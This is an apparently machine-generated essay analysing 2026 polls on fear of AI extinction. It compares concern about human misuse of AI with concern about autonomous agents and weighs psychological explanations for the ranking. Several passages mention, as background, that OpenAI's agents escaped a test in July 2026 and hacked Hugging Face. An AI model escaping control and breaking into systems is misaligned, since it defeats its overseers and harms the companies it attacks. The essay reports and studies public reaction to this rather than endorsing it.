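The earliest of the eight polls was by Public First, a London polling company, for the news outlet Politico. It asked 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% said this was "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant, 26% moderate, and 22% very small or zero.

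The first three groups add up to 63%, and Landymore's headline calls this majority terrified. That overstates the result, since someone who calls a risk moderate may feel calm about it. Without the "moderate" group, the share falls to 37%.

The 17% figure is also hard to take literally. In The Argument's poll that spring, most voters who thought extinction likely did not put AI among their two most important issues. People who were almost certain that AI would kill everyone would presumably rank it that high, so many of the 17% probably meant that they were very worried, or very angry with AI companies.

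Three other polls asked about threats to humanity in the following month.

- Quinnipiac asked 1,202 adults, from 24 to 27 September, how concerned they were that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. Thirty-eight per cent were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, which makes 73%. The other answers were "not so concerned" (14%) and "not concerned at all" (11%).
- Reuters and the polling company Ipsos ran a six-day survey that ended on 5 October. As CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports, 62% of registered voters said the technology could get out of control and risk the future of humankind.
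- ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos asked members of Ipsos's online panel, from 9 to 13 October, to judge several possible results of the growth of AI. In The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction.

| Source of the figure | What people judged | Any substantial worry or risk | Strongest answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
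| The Express Tribune | How great the risk is that AI could destroy humanity | 63% | 37% (almost certain or significant) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | How concerned they are that future AI could threaten survival | 73% | 38% (very concerned) |
| CNA | Whether AI could get out of control and risk humankind's future | 62% | |
| The Pulse of NH | How high the risk of human extinction is | | 33% (high risk) |

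The headline figures range from 33% to 73%, mostly because pollsters differed in which answers they counted. In polls that separate strong answers from mild ones, the strong group is between 33% and 38%, even though one poll asked about concern and the others about risk. Somewhat more than a third of Americans seem to have regarded the end of humanity as a serious prospect that autumn, and a similar share seem to have had a milder worry.

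These questions are about existential risk, which misuse could also cause, and only the Reuters/Ipsos question mentions control. King Charles combined the two fears when he spoke to technology leaders about the "existential dangers" of AI falling into the wrong hands, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*.

Public First asked its question in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain on the same days, with more than 2,000 people in each country. irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian article about the results, reports that between 55% and 65% of people in each of the six countries, including the United States, saw at least a moderate risk. The American figure of 63% was near the top of this narrow range. Americans differed more from the others at the extreme, with 17% thinking destruction almost certain, compared with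 a six-country average of 12%.

Almost one in four British people also told the polling company Opinium that they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of the warnings. Among people aged 18 to 34, it was about a third. Most had cut down rather than stopped. People are not very good at explaining their own habits, and some who had lost interest in AI anyway will have chosen the warnings as a more flattering reason. Still, few earlier surveys had asked whether fear of extinction affected what people did.

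### Hacking as a risk

The ABC/Post/Ipsos poll put the risk of extinction beside more ordinary ones.

| Possible result of the growth of AI | Saw a high risk | Nearest kind of fear |
|---|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% | Misuse or autonomous machines |
| Loss of many jobs | 65% | Side effect |
| People losing the ability to make decisions without AI | 62% | Side effect |
| More economic inequality | 54% | Side effect |
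| Human extinction | 33% | Autonomous machines or misuse |

The list has no item about AI taking over or escaping human control. The hacking item, which is closest to the summer's events, ranked first, with majorities in every party and age group. In Anthropic's survey a year earlier, job loss ranked first and rogue AI last.

"AI hacking secure computer systems" describes both OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and a criminal who uses a chatbot to break into a bank, and respondents had good reason to think of either. Its place at the top of the list therefore doesn't show that people most feared autonomous machines. Cyberattacks were also near the top of Zhang and Dafoe's list in 2018, before any agent escaped. The incidents may have contributed to the 73%, but nobody can tell how much without an earlier answer to the same question.

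On the extinction item, 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk. The partisan gap was wider on inequality, at 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans. The hacking item was the one that worried most people in both parties, though it is unclear what they took it to mean.

### Who does the harm

Two polls asked directly about fear of both autonomous machines and AI misuse. YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults for CBS News from 16 to 18 September, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. Respondents rated each worry separately. According to CBS News, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others.

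A week later, Quinnipiac asked respondents which concerned them more, AI that humans use to do harm to humanity or autonomous AI agents doing harm to humanity. Fifty-two per cent chose AI used by humans and 33% chose autonomous agents. Two per cent volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity, and 12% had no opinion.

Both options describe "harm to humanity" and neither has a date, so their wording differs only in who acts, which makes this the cleanest test so far.

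Respondents could still have made different assumptions. One may have pictured a dictator next year and a superintelligence in 2050, and so compared a near danger with a distant one. Quinnipiac's wording doesn't encourage that reading, but it doesn't rule it out.

The gap of 19 points is much too large to be a fluke of sampling, though the usual margin of error is the wrong one to apply to it. Quinnipiac's stated margin, 3.5 points, is for a single percentage. A gap between two answers to one question is less certain, because each person who switches from one answer to the other moves the gap by two people. For shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ in a simple random sample of *n* people, the 95% margin on the gap is

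1.96 × √[(*p*₁ + *p*₂ − (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²) / *n*]

With shares of 52% and 33% in a sample of 1,202, the margin of error on the gap is about 5.1 points. That assumes a simple random sample, which would have a margin of only 2.8 points on a single percentage. Quinnipiac reports 3.5, presumably because weighting the sample to match the population makes the results less precise. Increasing the margin on the gap in the same proportion gives about 6 points, so the true gap is probably between 13 and 25 points.

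Even if the 12% with no opinion had all chosen the agents, the agents would have had 45%, still behind the humans' 52%.

Several things make the answers harder to interpret. Only 2% gave no opinion on the survival question, compared with 12% here, so some people evidently found the choice hard or didn't know what an autonomous AI agent was. People may avoid choosing a term they don't recognise, which would lower the 33%. The order of the options could matter too. If interviewers read them over the telephone in the order given in Quinnipiac's release, the agents came last, which would have given them an advantage. Some respondents may also have chosen the humans while thinking of the escape from OpenAI's test, because they blamed a reckless company for what its agents did. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

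### What the 33% leaves out

Fear of runaway AI extended beyond the third of Americans who chose the agents in the forced choice. Since 73% of respondents were concerned about future AI threatening human survival and only 33% chose the agents, at least 40% of all respondents had this concern but did not choose the agents, which is more than half of those concerned.

At least a quarter of respondents must have both been concerned about survival and chosen the humans, because 73% and 52% add up to 125%. Some of these people probably think the danger to survival comes from humans with AI. Others may fear a machine takeover but fear human misuse even more. Quinnipiac didn't ask which, so the split within the 73% is unknown.

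Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, summarised the result by saying that Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. A safer summary is that many more Americans put that worry first.

The result does fit CBS News' ratings of a week earlier, which put the two worries in the same order.

### Too fast, whoever is to blame

Most other poll questions that autumn were about how fast AI should develop. In the AP-NORC poll of 24 to 28 September, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow. In a Public First poll, 48% favoured a pause because AI was already "good enough", and 31% wanted development to continue. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 55% thought a slowdown would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing, according to The Straits Times. When Quinnipiac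 offered four options, 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% chose to slow down.

It is hard to tell from these answers which fear is stronger, because a person afraid of runaway agents, a person afraid of fraudsters and a truck driver afraid for his job all have a reason to want AI to slow down. Kelly, one of the people the Associated Press interviewed about its poll, worried that people would overuse AI and become lazy.

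The AP-NORC priorities are a little more informative because respondents didn't simply call everything important. About 8 in 10 adults gave high importance to keeping AI under human control and to protecting workers, but only about half did so for promoting technological innovation, as the Los Angeles Times reports, and slightly fewer for competing with China. But the published priorities don't include stopping people from using AI to hurt others, so they don't show how that concern compares with keeping AI under human control.

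Public First found that about half the public thought AI leaders who warned of extinction were sincere, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. The 26% could still have been afraid of AI, because people who think a company is exaggerating its product's powers to sell it may well worry about what the company will do with the product.

### Whether fear of autonomous machines rose

Comparing polls that asked different questions can create the appearance of a rising trend. Monmouth University found 55% worried about a threat to human existence in January 2023, and Quinnipiac found 73% concerned about a threat to human survival in September 2026. The 18-point difference could come entirely from the wording. Quinnipiac asked about what future systems "could potentially" do, which is a very mild claim, and people can be concerned about something without being worried by it.

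Few of the poll questions were repeated, so there is little evidence of how opinion changed. Quinnipiac's release compares one of its other results with March but gives no earlier figure for the survival question or the forced choice. The published results from Public First, CBS News and the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll also include no earlier figures for questions with the same wording. Nobody can therefore say whether the split between humans and agents would have been different in June.

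The best evidence comes from Reuters and Ipsos, who asked voters in August 2025, almost a year before OpenAI's disclosure, whether AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind. Roughly the same share said yes then as in October 2026, when it was 62%, so the share may have moved a few points but did not surge. The question is closer to fear of autonomous machines than most, although "out of control" can also mean that no regulator is in charge, as it did for some people who wrote to Civiqs.

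A yes to this question means only that the respondent thinks the disaster is possible. Someone who thought so in 2025 and had become much more afraid of it by October 2026 would give the same answer both times. The result is good evidence that the fear didn't spread to many new people, but it doesn't show whether the fear grew stronger among those who already had it.

In that August 2025 poll of 4,446 adults, 77% worried that people could use AI to stir up political chaos, and 71% that it would put too many people out of work permanently (Newsmax, *Reuters/Ipsos Poll*, 2025). Misuse and job loss were already more common worries than loss of control, insofar as answers from all adults and from voters are comparable. In October 2026, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, compared with 73% for large corporations and 60% for illegal immigration, but that question differed from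 the one about permanent job loss.

| Repeated question | Earlier | After the incidents |
|---|---|---|
| AI could get out of control and risk humankind's future (voters) | Roughly the same (August 2025) | 62% (October 2026) |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race: liberals | 42% (2023) | 61% (September 2026) |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race: conservatives | 45% (2023) | 44% (September 2026) |
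| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
| AI has a negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) |

The last two rows measure general opinion of AI, not specific fears, and neither changed much. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) reports that 44% expected AI to do more harm than good in April 2025. Opinion had worsened by March 2026, months before the agents escaped. The rise from 36% in August to 39% in September in Reuters/Ipsos polls could be due to chance, although 39% is the highest reading since the question was first asked in March 2026. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Poll* reports a margin of error of 3 points for the September survey. If August's was similar, the margin on the difference is about 4 points.

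August is the awkward month for anyone who thinks the incidents themselves alarmed the public. The Hugging Face story was already out by then.

### Liberals and conservatives

Only the YouGov rows show a large change. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports that 36% of Americans were concerned in a late-2024 survey of 1,110 adults that used nearly the same wording. YouGov's own survey put the share at 43% in June 2025. So the figure can move seven points in half a year without any escaped-agent incidents.

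Among liberals, though, the share rose by 19 points between 2023 and September 2026. If liberals are about a quarter of adults and no one else's views changed, that would add about five points to the national figure. This is some evidence that fear of extinction rose, which conflicts mildly with the flat Reuters/Ipsos result. Both results can be right if liberals who already thought a disaster was possible became concerned about it.

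The rise among liberals is part of a broader reversal between the parties. In the Ipsos poll of May 2023, 70% of Trump's voters and 60% of Biden's saw risks to humanity. Public First asked a different question in September 2026, and 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Trump's said there was at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) shows that the two groups differed in how many called the risk significant, 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters, while 17% of each group thought destruction almost certain. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll of 18 to 21 September for The Economist, in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious.

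Politics is a more likely cause of that pattern than the break-ins at Hugging Face. Conservatives heard about the incidents too, yet their concern about extinction was a point lower than in 2023. A president whom liberals distrust was promoting AI and dismissing the warnings, which gave liberals a reason to worry more and his supporters a reason to worry less.

Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) covers a different question, whether people are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, which Pew asks every year in the same words. Among all adults, 50% were more concerned than excited in 2025 and 52% in June 2026. Among liberal Democrats the share rose from 45% in 2023 to 63% in 2026, and among conservative Republicans it fell by 14 points. These changes came before the public knew about the escaped agents, since Pew finished the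 survey in June and OpenAI first disclosed the escape in July.

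## Explanations of why misuse tends to rank above autonomous machines

Most surveys that cover both fears find more people worried about misuse than about autonomous machines. There are at least seven possible reasons, and several could be true at once. Someone may rank fraudsters above rogue machines because a fraudster once phoned them, because they distrust the companies that sell AI, and because the pollster listed four kinds of fraud but only one risk from autonomous machines.

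A good explanation also has to account for the large share of people, often a majority, who say they are worried when pollsters ask about extinction or loss of control without mentioning misuse. People would not answer this way if they simply dismissed runaway machines as nonsense.

### Experience of scams, tracking and deepfakes

Many people have received a scam message or seen a deepfake, but nobody has lived through a machine takeover. People tend to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Trippenbach and colleagues think reports of Adam Raine's suicide could make such deaths seem more common than they may be for this reason. If the heuristic also explains the ranking of fears, people should think familiar kinds of harm are more likely than unfamiliar ones.

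Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, asked 960 Americans in August 2025 to imagine a chatbot called Waso. Each person read one of 24 short scenarios, many of them adapted from real incidents. In one, a cook asks for a nut-free recipe and gets one containing nuts. In another, a newspaper writer uses the chatbot to make up a fatal train accident. Some participants read only the start of their scenario and said what could go wrong. Others read all of it and judged how likely something similar was in the real world.

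Participants rated most of the failures as likely, especially those that came from how people use the tool. Everyone who read about pupils getting a chatbot to write their essays called it very likely, but only one person who read about a chatbot summarising an article in gibberish said the same. Participants tended to rate physical harm, such as injury or death, as less likely than other harm. Li and colleagues suggest that the answers reflect the news, because failures of use were also the most common kind in an earlier analysis of reported incidents.

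This fits the explanation, with two reservations. First, "use" includes a lawyer who copies the chatbot's work into a court filing without checking it, which is careless but not malicious. Second, when participants had to think of a failure themselves, they mostly mentioned poor answers (27.8%) and invented facts (26.7%), and rarely malicious use. One possible reason is that most scenarios cast the participant as the user, and people may not readily imagine themselves as criminals. The result also fits people's experience, since chatbot users see many more wrong answers than crimes. Mistakes were also the largest category in Civiqs' typed answers.

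An earlier study, *Safety Perceptions of Generative AI Conversational Agents* (Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues, 2025), seems to contradict this one. It asked 123 Americans how likely chatbots were to produce various bad outputs, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). People thought most of the risks unlikely, with a median of 1.5 for offensive language and 2 for discrimination. Unhelpful or false information was a partial exception, with a median of 3.

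Li and colleagues think their participants gave higher answers than Tolsdorf and colleagues' participants because realistic stories make risks easier to believe. The questions were also different. Tolsdorf and colleagues asked what a chatbot would produce, whereas Li and colleagues asked whether something similar would happen in the real world, which is easier to agree with. Tolsdorf and colleagues also left out malicious uses because people can't observe them in an ordinary conversation with a chatbot, so their study provides no evidence about how misuse ranks.

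A realistic story doesn't always increase concern. In *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026), 139 people, mostly technology students, rated 12 named risks, such as privacy and autonomous weapons. They also rated ten realistic uses of AI, such as drones that respond to threats automatically, but weren't told what the danger was. They were much more concerned about the named risks. A story seems to increase concern when it spells out the danger or when people have to look for the danger, as they did in Li and colleagues' study.

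Experience is the best-supported reason why misuse seems likely to people, but none of these studies asked people to choose between misuse and autonomous machines. A direct test would ask people who have lost money to an AI scam, and people who haven't, which they fear more.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

In the 1970s the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues began to study why some dangers frighten people more than others. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* describes how they had people rate 30 activities and technologies on nine characteristics, including how new the risk was, whether people took it voluntarily, how much control they had over it, and whether it killed people one at a time or in large numbers. They then used factor analysis to find which characteristics went together. Researchers have repeatedly found three groups: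 dread, the unknown, and the number of people exposed.

Slovic's best-known work is on dread and unfamiliarity. According to *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, people dread a hazard that is uncontrollable, fatal, involuntary, potentially catastrophic and dangerous to future generations. A hazard is unfamiliar if people can't observe it, know little about it and would feel its effects only later.

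A machine takeover has nearly all of these features. Fraud is familiar, usually survivable, and partly avoidable. Slovic's dimensions therefore predict that people would fear autonomous machines more, but most polls find the opposite.

One way to resolve this is to consider probability. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* describes an older view in which perceived risk is the importance of an outcome multiplied by its likelihood. It mentions nuclear war as something people dread but think fairly improbable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone scores a machine takeover at 100 for seriousness with a 1% chance of happening, and AI fraud at 5 with a 60% chance. Fraud then ranks first, with a score of 3 against 1 for the takeover. If the same person raised the chance of a takeover to 5%, its score would be 5 and it would rank first. A question that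 asks people to rate a takeover might mostly measure how serious they think it would be, while a forced choice might measure seriousness multiplied by likelihood.

Research on AI gives this idea only partial support. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), people rated many possible future developments in AI for likelihood, risk, benefit and value. The value they gave a development was related to the risk and benefit they saw in it, but had little to do with how likely they thought it was. Dolan (2025), in *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI’s risks*, reports that usefulness mattered more than risk to these judgements. Similarly, the AI experts in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) rated developments in AI as more likely but less risky than the public did.

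These results fit the high ratings for takeover, because they show that people can strongly dislike an outcome without expecting it. They support the multiplication idea less well, since under that idea likelihood should matter a good deal. But likelihood may matter more when people decide what to worry about first than when they judge whether an outcome would be good or bad.

The role of control is also less certain than Slovic's dimensions suggest. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026), which retested the dimensions, found that catastrophic impact, fatal consequences and the feeling of dread consistently formed one dimension, and being unknown to the public and to scientists formed another. But for half of the hazards, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a separate third factor. Americans do care about control over AI. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They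 Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a survey by Rutgers University researchers in the summer of 2026, in which fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure, though 34% would let it assist with hiring.

Misuse of AI, like a machine takeover, can be catastrophic and fatal. A pathogen that a terrorist designs with AI should arouse plenty of dread, and so should a government that watches everyone, since its victims neither choose the risk nor control it. Dread probably helps to explain why so many people say they worry about takeover, but it doesn't explain why misuse ranks higher.

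### Distance, death and exponential growth

Psychological distance is how remote something feels in time, place or likelihood, or because it would happen to other people. A machine takeover is distant in most of these ways, so if distance reduces worry, people should worry less about it than about a scam.

Distance from oneself doesn't seem to have this effect with AI, since people apparently see more danger in it when they think about society as a whole. In an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 48.6% thought AI very or extremely risky for society, and 34.7% thought it that risky for the average American. Clearer Thinking's participants also worried more about society than about themselves.

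Distance in time is harder to rule out as an explanation. Quinnipiac's forced-choice question gave no date, so many people who answered it may have imagined the misuse happening sooner. Pollsters could test this by asking half the sample about the next year and the other half about 2050. If the gap between the two fears were the same in both halves, distance in time would not explain it.

Trippenbach and colleagues propose three further barriers, which are meant to explain why warnings about extinction don't move people to act.

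The first explanation is reluctance to think about death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people defensive, so they cling to their existing views and avoid or reject the message. That should apply to any message about mass death, whether a machine or a person causes it. But in Trippenbach and colleagues' own message test, weapons of mass destruction did better than existential risk. Both options in Quinnipiac's question also described harm to humanity. Fear of death may well make it harder to campaign about extinction, but it doesn't obviously explain why people would fear misuse more than autonomous machines.

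Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, affected public opinion and policy even though its subject was mass death. They argue that people could relate to it because of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and because millions had lived through the Second World War. If so, the film had an effect because people could compare the danger with something real, which supports the explanation from experience.

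Another proposed barrier is that people underestimate exponential growth. Suppose an AI system can do tasks that take a person one hour, and that this length doubles every four months. After three years it has doubled nine times, to 512 hours, or about three months of full-time work. Someone who expects another hour every four months would predict ten hours. People who make this mistake will think a dangerously capable machine is much further away than it is. Trippenbach and colleagues note that even highly educated people make it, including some who know about the bias.

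The public may not expect AI to develop slowly. In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, the median respondent gave a 54% chance that machines would do almost all economically relevant work better than people by 2028. Faster progress would also help criminals, so underestimating the pace should reduce fear of misuse as well.

The third barrier is that people find it hard to engage with something they can't relate to their own lives. This resembles the explanation from experience and rests on the same evidence. Trippenbach and colleagues cite general psychological research for all three barriers, but their experiment compared messages and didn't measure whether participants faced any of them.

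### Distrust of people and companies

Distrust of companies and governments could make AI misuse easier to believe in than a threat from autonomous machines. Most people need no new beliefs about these institutions to expect them to abuse AI, while fearing an autonomous machine also requires believing that software can have aims of its own.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that many people see AI as one part of a system that isn't working for them. They base this on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, in which people on lower incomes were more concerned about AI. Better-off people also tend to trust institutions more.

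People also blame humans when a machine causes harm. Li and colleagues cite a study by Lima and colleagues in which people overwhelmingly blamed an algorithm's developers or users for the harm it did. In Li and colleagues' own survey, 48.9% said that governments and regulators should deal with AI's potential harms, and 46.7% named AI companies. Being responsible for dealing with harm isn't the same as being to blame for it, but many participants gave "They built it" as a reason for naming the companies. Some of those who chose humans in Quinnipiac's poll may have reasoned this way about OpenAI's escaped agents.

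Statistical studies link distrust to concern about AI in general. Yang, Krause and colleagues found in a nationally representative survey that Americans who trusted those in charge of AI to manage it responsibly supported it more, partly because they saw less risk and more benefit. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) sorted 5,255 American adults into four groups by their answers to a 2024 survey, and the most concerned group was also the most distrustful. The causation could run the other way, since someone alarmed by AI may come to distrust the people building it.

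Rutgers surveys provide better evidence that confidence in AI depends on who is in charge. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, the share had fallen to 44% among Democrats and risen to 56% among Republicans, while the overall share had barely moved. Both parties had seen the same changes in the technology, but the presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican.

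But distrust should increase both fears, because a careless company could let a dangerous machine escape. Concern about extinction has risen among liberals since 2023, as one would expect from their distrust of those in charge. Distrust can explain the ranking only if it increases fear of misuse more. To test this, a survey could ask people to pick either human misuse or autonomous machines as the greater threat, and check whether those who distrust AI companies pick misuse more often than those who trust them. Until someone makes that comparison, distrust is a well-documented attitude that probably contributes to the ranking.

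### Fiction

Films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* could raise fear of autonomous machines, because a vivid picture of a machine revolt should make one seem more likely. They could also lower that fear by leading people to associate a revolt with actors and special effects. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that audiences end up putting a takeover in the same category as superhero villains.

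Some survey answers are consistent with this. In Cave and colleagues' British survey, more people had heard the story of computers overtaking humans than thought it likely. But the Americans who told Civiqs that they feared autonomous AI often named *The Terminator*, so for at least some people the film hadn't made the danger seem ridiculous.

Fiction such as *The Day After* shows that a fictional portrayal doesn't have to make a danger seem unreal. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite evidence that the television series *Black Mirror* influences public discussion of technology. Many of its episodes are about people misusing technology, so fiction can feed fear of misuse as well as fear of autonomous machines.

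In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped and hacked another company, which was part of what happens in the films. If people had been dismissing the danger because it came from films, more of them should then have started to take it seriously. But the share of American voters who thought AI could get out of control was about the same that October as in August 2025, and in September most people still chose humans over agents as the greater danger. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the agents broke into computers and didn't kill anyone.

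A larger problem is that this explanation fits almost any result. High fear of machines could be explained by vivid films, and low fear by audiences dismissing those films. Fiction has surely shaped how people describe a machine revolt, but there is little evidence that it affects where they rank one among AI risks.

### Using AI

*AGI imagined* predicts that people will see less risk in AI as it becomes familiar, useful and better regulated, as has happened with other technologies. This could lead people to fear misuse more than autonomous machines if using a chatbot made them less afraid of the machine itself but showed them how easily it writes a convincing fake letter.

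Several studies find that people who use AI more worry about it less. Tolsdorf and colleagues divided participants into three groups. Frequent users made up 41% of the group that saw the most risk and two-thirds of the group that saw the least. Civiqs found that the most frequent users had very positive opinions of AI, though there were relatively few of them. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024 and found that the main things associated with their level of concern were previous use of a tool such as ChatGPT, trust in science, a preference for caution over unrestricted innovation, and gender.

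In Rutgers' survey of 5,154 adults, from 5 July to 1 August 2026, 48% of daily AI users were worried about AI, compared with half of all adults. Daily users were 27% of the sample, so about 51% of everyone else must have been worried, a gap of only three points.

Americans have also not become calmer about AI as more of them use it. The share of adults who had tried a major AI tool rose from 50% in November 2024 to 72% in the summer of 2026, while the share who said they were angry about AI rose from 19% to 30%. In Gallup's polls, the share who felt at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% to 70% in two years, and the share who thought it did more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in the second of those years. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* also found no improvement in Americans' views between 2024 and 2025.

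These findings are easier to reconcile if early users were mostly people who already liked AI. By 2026, 31% of employed adults told the Rutgers researchers that their job required them to use it. Someone whose employer requires a chatbot may use it daily and resent it. The surveys also ask different things, and a person can have a good opinion of a tool and still worry about what it will lead to.

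Even if using AI reduces worry, it may not reduce fear of autonomous machines. Palm and colleagues describe research by Horowitz and colleagues in which people with more knowledge and experience of AI were more supportive of several uses, including self-driving cars and autonomous surgery, but not of autonomous weapons. Using AI also doesn't seem to teach people much about how it works. Of the daily users in Rutgers' survey, 82% said they understood the basics, but on average they judged 49% of 12 statements about AI correctly, compared with 48% for all adults. There is little reason to think that AI use explains the ranking.

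### The question itself

Survey lists that include several kinds of misuse but only one kind of machine revolt favour misuse, as do items that describe a rogue AI only in its most extreme form. Question format clearly affects the size of the gap. Misuse (including privacy) led autonomous AI by more than three to one in Civiqs' typed answers, but by only about one and a half to one in Quinnipiac's forced choice. In CBS News' ratings, a majority were worried about each.

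But misuse came first in all three formats, including the forced choice, where the wording was balanced. The order of the items can't explain every result either. *What concerns people about AI?*, by Travis M., reports that Clearer Thinking showed its 16 worries in random order, and each of the top three was still a kind of misuse.

The same survey found in a randomised test that longer descriptions made little difference. Unlike most of the evidence for the other explanations, a randomised test can show cause and effect. But this one varied only the length of the descriptions, not the danger's name or severity. A better test would describe the same harm, such as a power cut affecting a million people, and vary only whether a criminal or an AI system caused it. On present evidence, the way the question is asked explains much of the size of the gap, but probably not why misuse ranks higher.

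### High ratings for takeover

| Explanation | Would it put misuse first? | Would it also make takeover ratings high? | Evidence from research on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | Yes | No | People rate failures of use as likelier |
| Dread and unfamiliarity | No | Yes | Rating studies, without a comparison of the two fears |
| Psychological distance | Yes, if misuse seems nearer | No | Mixed |
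| Avoidance of death | No | No | Untested |
| Underestimating exponential growth | Only if it affects fear of machines more | No | Untested |
| Distrust | Yes, if it affects fear of misuse more | Yes | Surveys link it to concern in general |
| Fiction | Possibly | Possibly | A few survey answers |
| Using AI | Possibly | No | Conflicting |
| The question | Partly | Yes, since ratings bunch together | One randomised test of short and long descriptions |

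Experience and dread together explain the poll results better than either does alone. People who have encountered fraud but not an AI takeover will put fraud first when they have to choose, and people who find the idea of a takeover horrifying will say so when asked about it. Distrust alone could explain both results, but only under an assumption that nobody has tested.

The ratings are also high partly because some people worry about most things. In Clearer Thinking's survey, a single factor accounted for about 50% of the variation in answers to all 16 worries. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* similarly found that the group least concerned about AI also saw the fewest problems with driving in their communities. A poll that asks only about takeover will therefore count many people who would have said yes to most other dangers too.

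### Differences by age, sex and country

Women tend to worry more about AI than men do. Brookings' *Why people mistrust AI advancements* suggests that this may be because women's jobs are more exposed to AI and AI may reinforce existing biases against them. Travis M. found a small difference in overall concern, and women were somewhat more worried about both armed drones and inequality (a correlation of 0.17 for each). So the difference isn't confined to misuse, autonomous machines or side effects, and it does little to explain why one ranks above another.

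Young adults are the most likely to use AI, so they should be the least worried if using it reduced worry. But Gallup found that 47% of Americans aged 18 to 29 thought AI did more harm than good in 2026, up from 27% in 2024 and above the 39% for all adults. Over the past year, the share of that age group with no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 29% to 41%. These figures are consistent with distrust as an explanation, but not with familiarity. The distrust may not extend to fear of extinction, since Monmouth's 2023 poll found that people under 35 were less worried about that than older people.

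Evidence from other countries is thinner. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) compared Germany and China and found that Chinese participants gave misuse by criminals the highest risk score, far above AI surpassing human intelligence. American politics can't explain that result, but experience of crime might, because criminals use AI in many countries.

None of the explanations predicts the clearest difference in Clearer Thinking's data. People who described themselves as more spiritual were more concerned about armed drones that choose their own targets (a correlation of 0.25) and about superintelligence (0.20). Spirituality did not correlate above 0.15 with any of the three leading worries, which were misinformation, scams and authoritarian control. These correlations are modest, but they separate worries about machines that act for themselves from worries about people who misuse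 machines. Lee thought in 1966 that computers unsettled people by doing what only humans were supposed to do, and that may still bother some people more than crime does.
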